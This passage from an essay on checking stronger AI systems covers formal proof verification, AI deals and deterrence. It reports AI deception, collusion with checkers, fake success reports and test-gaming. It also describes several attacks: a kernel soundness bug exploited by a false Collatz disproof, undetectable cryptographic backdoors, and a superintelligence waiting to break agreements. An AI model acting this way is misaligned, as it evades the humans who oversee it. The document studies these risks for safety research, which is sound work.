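Something similar can happen without any deception. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counted about 290 results that came with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code"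 could easily have assumed it did.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case for the statement check. Its formal statement was part of Mathlib long before Alpöge's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), submitted in March 2025, describes that statement, which takes two lines once Mathlib has defined the zeta function. Experts had examined those lines, and the prover had no part in writing them.

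Other theorems need much longer statements. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. Buzzard estimates that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most complicated definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against errors that would make it easier to prove, such as a definition so broad that it lets extra groups onto the list.

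Checkers may also lack a computer powerful enough to compile the code. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Buzzard had no particular reason to suspect tampering, but he was checking Anthropic's work on Anthropic's computer. An inspector dealing with an AI civilisation could not safely do that. The Riemann proof was easier to check independently, and dozens of people compiled it and got identical files.

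Code that compiles may still prove something other than what its title suggests. Buzzard worried that somebody could change a definition or add an axiom deep inside a huge codebase, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证*, 2026). An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a false one could make a false theorem provable. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

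To guard against a kernel bug, the checkers exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran several kernels on it. Using the exported file also protected them from any malicious code in the original files. Sutherland records that nanoda, a kernel written in the programming language Rust, accepted the proof in 28 minutes. Another kernel, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Older versions of two kernels gave no verdict because they did not support one of the proof's constructions, a failure of completeness that is much less worrying than accepting a false proof.

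This is very strong evidence for premise 1, because an expert and a leading AI took months to find a proof for a problem that had been open for 167 years, and a computer could check the result in minutes. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because Alpöge wanted people to find any mistakes and nobody involved was trying to plant one.

Longer proofs still take more time and memory to check. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He warns that present methods of checking with outside kernels will not scale to developments of that size. The fastest check of the Riemann proof used about 50 gigabytes of memory. If time and memory grew in proportion to length, a billion lines would take about three hours and three terabytes. A government or a large company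 could do that, but fewer people could repeat the check themselves.

### A false proof that passed

Four months earlier, Lean had accepted a false proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the independent kernel that people used as a second check.

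Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the disproof did not depend on how numbers behave, and the same trick could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel did not check part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda checked that part but did not verify a name in one kind of expression. The false proof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the part that Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

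Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Either way, the case shows why it is risky to multiply the failure rates of different checkers. A proof that goes wrong by accident is unlikely to hit a separate bug in each checker, but a clever prover can search for one that does.

The choice of theorem also helped the defenders. Kumar had published his result openly, and experts examined it at once because a disproof of Collatz would be sensational. A cheating prover could instead use the same bug on a dull claim about a piece of software, which nobody would think to investigate.

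Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blamed the size of Lean's kernel in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Lean builds complicated kinds of definition into its kernel, whereas other systems derive them outside the kernel from a few basic rules. Those derivations are tedious, but a mistake in them cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction. Paulson also doubted the value of second checkers, because he knew of none that had caught an error the original kernel missed.

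Almost immediately afterwards, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that it found several and that nanoda caught them all. This weakens Paulson's point about second checkers but supports his point about size, since a larger kernel gave the AI more places to look.

Some people suggested restricting the Lean features through which an attacker could reach the bug. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could reach it without those features by writing the compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, whatever produced them. The Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious code.

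### When AI helps to build the checker

Lean began to ship in October with con-leche, the kernel that later checked the Riemann proof in about three minutes. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts describes something that exists in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. De Moura explains that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. It would have ruled out the bug that the Collatz disproof used.

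A correct program can still give wrong results if the software that runs it has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with another tool that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's method. The same mistake is unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels is safer than one that passes only one.

Claude helped to find the Riemann proof and wrote one of the kernels that accepted it. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This appears to break the rule against checking a proof with the prover's own tools, because an AI could try to pass off false proofs by writing a kernel that accepts them.

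The consistency proof is the main protection against this. People don't have to trust Claude's account of con-leche, because Lean's official kernel checks the proof. Somebody still has to read the statement of that proof and confirm that it means what de Moura says, but that is much easier than reading the proof. To hide a flaw in con-leche, an AI would first have to know of a bug in the official kernel that people haven't found, and exploit it in the consistency proof. To get a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis accepted, it would also have to get the proof past nanoda and lean4lean, another separate kernel.

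So a weaker party can accept an AI's help with its checker if it can verify that help, as it can with a consistency proof or a bug report. Help with running the checks is harder to verify, since an agent could report a success that never happened. This mattered little for the Riemann proof because many other people ran the same checks themselves.

This method needs at least one trustworthy kernel to start with. People wrote Lean's official kernel before AI could do such work, and they can still read all of it. If every kernel came from the same AI, agreement among them would mean much less. These proofs also don't cover the chips that run the kernels, so a weaker party would still need computers that the AI had not built.

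### Faithful translation

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but people usually start from a statement in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that faithful translation is the much harder problem. They distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In one, the AI only has to find a Lean proof of a theorem that somebody has already translated correctly. In the other, the AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing the meaning.

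Their simplest example concerns the expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a false proof of this into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model produced a Lean proof with the correct factors. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is still wrong.

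Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version uses five, so the Lean result is weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they object to people treating the code as a check on every step of the paper.

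They also prove that no algorithm can translate faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook defines a number using the smallest *n* for which a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. If there is no such *n*, the definition is empty and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. But no algorithm can tell for every equation of this kind whether such an *n* exists, even if it could solve Turing's halting problem. In Lean, it is easy to miss that a translated definition is empty, because Mathlib gives 0 as the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers. A translation can therefore compile and prove facts about a number that the textbook did not define.

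This theorem is about the worst case, and a verifier can avoid part of the difficulty by rejecting any definition that comes without a proof that the thing defined exists. That would exclude some good definitions, just as Christiano's customer sends back some programs that do halt. But no rule of this kind catches a translator that replaces "there are infinitely many odd numbers" with "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true and Lean can check proofs of both, so somebody who knows what the original meant has to compare the two statements.

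AIs are not yet reliable at making that comparison. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified pieces of Lean. Other AIs had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined the translation of one book and found no target statement without a fatal error. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a translation must compile and two AI models from different companies must judge it faithful. The two models could still miss the same errors, so people would need to check a sample of their verdicts.

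None of this casts doubt on the Riemann hypothesis. People had translated the statement themselves, and Alpöge released only the Lean code, so nobody was using that code as evidence that a published paper was correct. The objection applies to the unpublished written versions and to any account of the proof that an AI now writes in English. Lean's check does not cover these, so a reader could learn a false explanation of a true theorem from them.

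### Knowing that a theorem is true

In a post, the astrophysicist Angela Collier mocked a 250,000-page Riemann proof that she said its owner did not understand and nobody else could check. The blogger sunshowers replied in *When science communicators spread misinformation* (2026) that people can check it, because a system like Lean can test whether a proof is valid even if nobody understands it. Sunshowers is right on the narrow question of checking, since Collier's joke depends on the old assumption that checking a proof means reading it.

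Many mathematicians want more than a correct answer. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from. They value ordinary proofs partly because a reader can, in principle, check one without trusting anyone else. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but considers this basically an appeal to authority (Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). He wants mathematicians to keep questioning results until they have convinced themselves.

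Friedman has a point, since almost nobody who accepts the Riemann proof has studied Lean's kernel. But the authority they rely on is the checker, not the prover. A sceptic can rerun the check, use a different kernel or write a new one without taking Alpöge's or Claude's word for anything. For a weaker party, the whole purpose of checking is to avoid having to trust the prover.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. But according to Torres, Aaronson thought it would take years to extract the proof's ideas. Work on this began within hours, when *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divided the argument into 14 components and linked them to the Lean code. It locates the main difficulty in a single estimate about sums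 over prime numbers. The steps from that estimate to the hypothesis are much better understood.

A party to an agreement often doesn't need to understand a proof to use it. If a kernel accepts a proof that a control program never cuts the power supply, humans can rely on the program without knowing why the proof works. But if engineers later add a sensor, the old proof may no longer apply, and people who never understood it would have to ask the AI for another. They would also have trouble knowing what else to ask the AI to prove. Mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis in two lines because they had studied the zeta function for generations. People who don't understand a power grid may ask for proof that nobody can switch it off, but not think to ask whether somebody could lower the voltage until nothing works.

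## Checking whether a stronger mind will keep its promises

A kernel can confirm that a control program never cuts the power supply, but not that the AI civilisation will still be running that program next year. To rely on an agreement, humans have to check the other party as well as its answers.

The weaker parties might check three things about a stronger AI. A *result* is something it has delivered, such as the program. *Conduct* is what it does while the agreement is in force, which the meters on the power lines measure. A *disposition* is what it would do in situations it has not yet faced. Unlike results and conduct, a disposition may leave no traces. The AI's disposition matters most when it is about to gain the power to ignore the agreement. Until then, an AI that means to keep its word and one that is waiting for its chance would both behave well.

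### Stopping a breach and noticing one

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments could check each other's AI projects. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. These checks would mostly reveal a breach after it had started, but a limit on cabling could prevent one. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting a group of, say, 128 chips with fast links but giving the group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which involves sending little data, but they could not efficiently join a large training run because that requires exchanging far more.

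Prevention is more useful to a weaker party than detection, because it helps even if that party could do nothing about a breach. But every preventive check still requires some trust. Suppose a child promises not to play a video game during exam week, and the parents lock the console in a safe with a timer. They have to trust that the safe works, which they can test, and that locking up the console will stop the child from playing, which depends on whether the child has a friend with one. If they install an alert on the console instead, they face the same two problems, and they find out only after the child has started playing.

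Two failures in cryptocurrency show the difference. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program paid out each withdrawal before reducing the balance, so one withdrawal could trigger another before the first was deducted. In 2016 an attacker used this flaw to drain about $50 million. The mechanism was faulty, and trying to formally prove the right property would have exposed the fault.

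Terra failed even though its code worked. Its program let anyone swap one unit of a currency called UST for a dollar's worth of another currency, Luna, and people expected this to keep UST at a dollar. In 2022 holders lost confidence and rushed to swap. The program issued more and more Luna to pay them, and Luna's price collapsed. The two currencies lost about $45 billion in value in under a week. The code could have passed a formal check, because it worked the same way whether or not people still wanted Luna.

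Humans who put a circuit breaker they trust on every power line would be in the parents' position. They could test the breakers thoroughly, but they would still have to guess what else the AI civilisation could do to them. The more capable it is, the more ways round the breakers it is likely to find. A check on its disposition would be so valuable because an AI that wanted to keep the agreement would not look for ways round it.

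### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied an ideal case in which each party can read the other's disposition directly. They usually start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves four.

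Informing shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does, from two years to one if the other stays silent and from four to three if the other informs. Two prisoners who reason this way each serve three years, although they could have served two by both staying silent. With only one round, neither can punish the other for informing, as each could if they expected to play many more.

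In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise informs. If both players submit it, both serve two years. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program informs, and the player who switched serves at least three years. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. This equilibrium is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy would make both programs inform.

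In 2014 researchers working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a sturdier program, FairBot. It cooperates, which here means staying silent, if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles what happens. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument then goes as follows:

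1. Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *S* has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *S* true.
3. Anyone can derive step 2 from the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove that if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, *S* has a proof, so each FairBot finds one and cooperates.

The two FairBots don't need to share code or even a programming language. Against a program that always informs, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and informs too. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely exploit that program. The researchers also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but informs on unconditional cooperators.

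These programs search through proofs with no time limit. In 2019 Andrew Critch showed that a version with a long but limited search also works. The same year, Caspar Oesterheld described a program that needs no proofs. Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. If both players use it, the simulations nest about 20 deep on average before one cooperates unconditionally, and each of the others then copies that choice. A weaker party couldn't use this method, because simulating a stronger mind takes at least as much computing as running it.

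AIs that can read each other's commitments may still reach a bad outcome. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each sees the other's action only after a delay, both may lock in the demand, and their successors can't both have 60 per cent.

### The used-car seller

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI believe that humans can't take part in deals of this kind. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that cares nothing for people and that people could still shut down. It promises that if humans let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful.

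Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the AI to keep this promise out of honour. They think humans evolved a distaste for cheating because their ancestors dealt repeatedly with the same people, and because a general instinct was easier for evolution to produce than a calculation about reputation. They doubt that AI training would produce the same instinct. Even humans have often broken their word to people too weak to resist, for example by violating many treaties with Native Americans.

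The AI might instead keep its promise because that was the only way to get the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it might be able to bind itself. But an AI that has bound itself, one that is lying and one that is mistaken about its future self would all make the same promise, and humans couldn't tell the three apart. A sincere young AI might be unable to bind the mind it grows into, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

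They compare the situation to buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80 per cent likely to work. The seller knows which cars work and which customers are mechanics, so he sells working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. He has a reason to be honest only with customers who would otherwise refuse to buy. Humanity is not such a customer, because a superintelligence looking back would know that humans would have released it whether or not it meant to keep its word.

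Humans could have a second AI check the first, as a customer might hire a mechanic. In 2022, Yudkowsky explained in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* why this could fail. If one AI designed a machine and another checked the design for humans, the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let the design through. The checker could verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, and humans could not match the offer. Yudkowsky expected 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

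This argument assumes that the superintelligences can understand each other. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* traces that assumption to early discussions of AI safety, which often imagined future AIs with elegant designs that similar minds could read. Today's AIs are neural networks with a huge number of settings, and even their developers can't read most of what they do. If future AIs can't read each other either, they will have to rely on simpler ways of making commitments, some of which humans might also be able to check. But superintelligences might redesign themselves to be readable. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that two of them could jointly build a third AI that both trusted and hand over power to it in small steps.

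### A device that is simpler than a mind

The car buyer could ask the seller to deposit $10,000 with a bank, which would pay it to the buyer if the car broke down within a year. A seller with a reliable car would lose little by agreeing, while one with a broken car would refuse. The buyer then doesn't have to become a mechanic, because he only has to understand the deposit and the bank, which are much simpler than a car.

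An AI could similarly tie its promise to a device that humans can understand. In the running example, it might hand over a power station, together with a control program and a proof that the program never cuts the supply. Computer scientists have used this approach since the 1990s, when George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*. An untrusted supplier sends a program and a proof that the program is safe, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. A human who accepts proofs from the AI only has to check them, whereas FairBot has to find its own proof about the other player.

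Yudkowsky and Soares object that humans couldn't tell whether the tools an AI gave them for reading its mind were real, and that an AI clever enough to build strong safeguards could also make them easy to get round later. The objection is strong against any safeguard that people have to accept on the AI's word. It is weaker against a proof, because a sound proof-checking kernel would reject a false proof however clever the AI that wrote it. But the proof covers only the program, and the AI could still interfere with the switches, cables or guards.

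They also point out that nobody knows a theorem that would mean an AI was good for everyone and that could be proved for an AI acting in an unpredictable world. This is a good reason to give up on proving that a mind is trustworthy, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a circuit breaker. The device can enforce only the terms built into it, so humans would still depend on the AI's goodwill for everything else.

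The supply of such devices is probably not the main limit. *Provably Safe AI* predicted that an AI could soon design, build and test a controller for an industrial process in an afternoon, with a formal proof, where a software team might take a year. The prediction looks reasonable now that AIs have written proofs millions of lines long.

Connecting a commitment device to the world is harder. *Lean-Verified Handshake* presents one for AI agents that can't read each other, with proofs that Lean has checked. Under its rules, cooperation is the only stable outcome that no other stable outcome improves on for everyone. However, the paper explicitly assumes a source of true reports about what has happened, and it includes an example of a source that fails this assumption. For two programs trading money, a public ledger may be good enough. If the device were meant to release a deposit when the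 AI civilisation built a weapon, someone would have to find the weapon.

A partial check of the AI itself might also help. Suppose half of all used cars are broken, and a quick inspection passes every working car but only one broken car in five. A car that passes has a 5 in 6 chance of working, so it is worth about $8,333 on average, and the buyer should pay the $8,000. But this assumes the seller picks broken cars at random. A seller who knew how the inspection worked would offer only those broken cars that pass it, and the buyer would learn nothing from the result. An AI that knew how humans tested its disposition could likewise choose behaviour that would pass the tests.

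### Rice's theorem and systems built to be checked

People sometimes argue that a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 rules out checking an AI's disposition at all. The theorem covers any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The property "eventually cuts the power" shows why. Someone could take a program that can't cut the power and add an instruction to cut it as soon as the program finishes. The new program would cut the power if and only if the original halts. An algorithm that could always predict a power cut could therefore always predict whether a program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

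The theorem applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. As with halting, a human verifier can avoid the difficulty by refusing any program that comes without a proof. Real computers also have limited memory, so a verifier could in principle settle any such question about them by trying every case. For a neural network of fixed size that gives one answer to each input, asking whether any input makes it break the agreement resembles the co-NP questions about faulty circuits, and there are far too many inputs to try them all.

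### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Somebody could also deliberately hide an input that makes a model misbehave. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how a dishonest supplier could do this. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans, and the company plants a *backdoor*. Anyone with a secret key can then get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application.

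One of their methods works for any model. The supplier adds a hidden step that looks for a valid digital signature in the fine details of the application, such as the last digits of the amounts, and reverses the decision if it finds one. The bank would have to forge a signature to discover this by testing, but it might find the step by reading the code.

Their other method survives even a full inspection, though only for certain simple kinds of model. Training these models requires many random numbers, which the supplier draws from a subtly different distribution that looks random to anyone without the key. Even with the entire model and all the training data, the bank couldn't distinguish it from an honestly trained one unless it could solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

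The hard problems that usually protect an honest party from a cheat in cryptography here protect the cheat from the inspector. If humans lived in Impagliazzo's Algorithmica and had its fast algorithm, they could search for the hidden trigger directly. In any of the worlds with secure cryptography, a stronger party could hide a trigger that no human could find. It might even break every code humans use while using codes humans can't break.

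Later work has extended both the attack and the defence. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to hide backdoors in a much broader class of neural networks, including language models. Their result assumes that honest suppliers also scramble their models before delivery, so a customer could avoid this attack by refusing scrambled models.

In the same year, Goldwasser and three co-authors showed that customers can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, computed with the same wrap-around arithmetic as sum-check. For an input *x*, the customer picks a random *r*, asks the model for the answers at *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second from the first. Each query looks completely random by itself, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. The result is right as long as the model answers nearly all inputs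 correctly. This method works only for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has found one in promise-keeping.

An AI that planned to break an agreement could wait until it believed humans could no longer stop it, which might not require any cryptography. Testers can tell an AI that it has escaped their control, but a capable one may notice that the story is false. Scher and Thiergart expect that designing AIs to refuse to violate international agreements is feasible for the systems of 2024 with a few years of serious work, but it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Humans can't confirm the result by inspecting the finished mind, so they would have to control how it was built.

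### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

A party that is keeping its promises may still refuse an inspection because it has other secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the same 1985 paper as interactive proofs, convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In the cola test, the friend already knows which bottle she poured from, so she learns from a right answer only that the man can taste the difference, not how he does it. More generally, a proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced a convincing fake record of the conversation by itself.

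Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied this idea to nuclear disarmament in 2014. An inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, and the host country doesn't want to reveal the warhead's design. Firing neutrons through the object and counting how many reach each detector would show whether it was real, but the counts would also form a picture of the inside. The protocol hides the picture:

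1. The inspector picks a warhead from a deployed missile as a reference, because a country is unlikely to deploy fakes.
2. The host secretly loads each detector with a starting count that fills the gap between the reference warhead's expected count and an agreed total. If the total is 1,000 and the expected count is 300, the starting count is 700.
3. The host prepares two identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference and which on the object.
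4. If the object matches the reference, every detector ends near 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture.

If a fake let 450 neutrons through to that detector, the detector's total would be 1,150. The host could load one set of detectors to suit the fake, but the inspector might use that set on the reference, where it would give the wrong total. The host would therefore have an even chance of being caught in each round. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

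The protocol checks only objects the host presents, so it can't show that the host has no other warheads. It also works only if the host can't build a fake that stops neutrons exactly as a warhead does. That is reasonable to assume between two countries with similarly skilled physicists. An AI civilisation might know how to build such a fake, so humans would want to test each object in several unrelated ways.

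Secrets are harder to protect when a check depends on human judgement. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) describe an AI that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to verify this conclusion without seeing the records, but the check requires a doctor to judge them. The paper proves that no general method can verify a conclusion and keep the underlying information secret when the check relies on an outside oracle, even if the verifier may work longer than the AI did.

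The proof uses a table with one row for each possible secret file and one column for each question about it. The oracle's answers are random. The AI claims to know a row in which every answer is favourable. A lying AI could pick any row and act exactly as an honest one would if that row were favourable. The verifier can catch the lie only by asking the oracle about that row, which requires knowing which row it is. Any reliable check therefore reveals the secret, and the same is true of debate.

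Chiesa and colleagues found a way round this. If the doctor digitally signs each answer, the AI can prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers that support its conclusion. The verifier can check the proof quickly, without an honest opponent or a robust computation. The AI civilisation's claims office could use this to defend its medical rulings without publishing anyone's records. But the verifier has to trust the doctor to sign only true answers. The proof is also an argument, so it protects humans only against an AI that can't forge the signatures or break the hash function.

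### When the AI has to trust humans

In the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, humans act first and depend on the AI afterwards. Other proposals reverse the order. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discusses deals in which an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans pay it later if they can verify that it complied and that it would spend the payment acceptably, so the AI takes the risk that humans won't pay.

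An AI has good reasons to doubt such an offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what AIs remember and perceive, and routinely test them on invented scenarios. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, writes that a company running an AI on its own computers could have fabricated a signed contract, or the website of a foundation that claims to honour deals with AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that AIs could offer to reveal security weaknesses or the signals they use to collude, but only if they have some basic trust that the humans' offer is not an elaborate lie.

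Several proposals try to build that trust through reputation. Redwood Research suggests a rule against deceiving AIs about deals, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is meant to let AIs trust a company's honest offers. Nardo would let the AI name people it trusts to keep a promise that no court would enforce. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about AI promises but think humans should keep their own. They object to how some users in 2024 promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying.

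Humans could also write a promise into a program that the AI can read, such as one that lists the conditions for ending each restriction on the AI. The AI would still need to know that humans were running that program. Potham argues that smart contracts and *escrow*, in which a third party holds the payment, could work even for an AI outside the company's control. But people can override such a program's results, as they did with the DAO. After the theft, most Ethereum users adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the money, even though the program had run exactly as written. An AI might worry that people would override its contract just as readily.

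An AI civilisation with its own sensors would be much harder to fool with forged documents, and it might even predict what humans will do better than they can. These abilities alone would not make it cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If humans can't see anything about the AI's choice before they make their own, its choice can't affect theirs, so it does better by defecting whatever it expects them to do. But if they can check even one simple device that determines part of what the AI will do, they can make their cooperation depend on that device, which gives the AI a reason to build it.

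## Why detecting a breach differs from being able to punish it

Humans can use their cooperation as leverage only if the AI civilisation would miss it. Similarly, detecting a breach helps them only if they can respond in a way that matters to the AI civilisation. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a country only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains from cheating. Because the debate was mostly about how to detect violations, he asked in an article the next year what would happen after detection. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes his warning that a country will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

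### A model of deterrence

Suppose that a breach gains the AI civilisation an amount *g*, that humans detect it with probability *q*, and that detection then costs the AI an amount *S*. If the AI cares only about these amounts, it will comply when

*q* × *S* ≥ *g*.

Suppose the AI gains *g* = 10 from a breach. If the penalty *S* is 20, a detection rate of one half makes the expected penalty 10, which is enough to cancel the gain. If *S* is 8, the AI comes out 2 ahead even when humans detect every breach. Better meters and proofs can raise the detection rate *q* to at most 1, but they don't increase the penalty.

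Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative measure puts things back as they were before the agreement. In the model, that makes *S* equal to *g*, so the violator gains on average unless detection is certain. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive measure goes further, but he thought the injured side would have to accept higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race to impose it, and he doubted that many governments would keep this up.

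Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, finds the same difficulty in a simple game. An AI wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. Suppose humans would lose 3 from a theft. They could respond by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI would lose 20 from this, but humans would lose 5. They would do better to put up with the theft, and an AI that knows this can treat *S* as zero. Humans who expected many more thefts might still punish the first one to discourage the rest, but only if they could bear the loss.

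Early detection can also reduce *g*. If inspectors find a weapons factory before it has made anything, the AI has paid for a building and gained nothing from it, but somebody still has to stop the factory from opening.

Boaz Barak, one of the designers of the warhead test, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection matters more than prevention in the most dangerous cases. He quotes a colleague's remark that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. The argument is mainly about people who want an AI's help with something like a biological weapon. If the AI refuses, they can rephrase the request or look elsewhere until they succeed once, but if a monitor flags suspicious requests for investigation, they have to escape notice every time. With a 5 per cent chance of a flag on each request, someone who makes 100 requests has a 99.4 per cent chance of being flagged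 at least once. The monitor can also flag requests on weaker evidence than a model would need to refuse them, because a false alarm takes only an investigator's time.

A burglar alarm deters burglars because the police may come. Barak's argument is convincing for human criminals, since governments are much stronger than nearly all of them. It does not apply to an AI civilisation that humans can't stop or punish.

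### How large a threat humans would need

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a bargaining model that gives an idea of how large *S* would have to be. The model starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. A party won't accept less than its disagreement point, but it may have to accept less than it had before the two parties met. For example, people who would lose half their land in a conflict might agree to give up a third of it.

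In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The outcome depends on several quantities:

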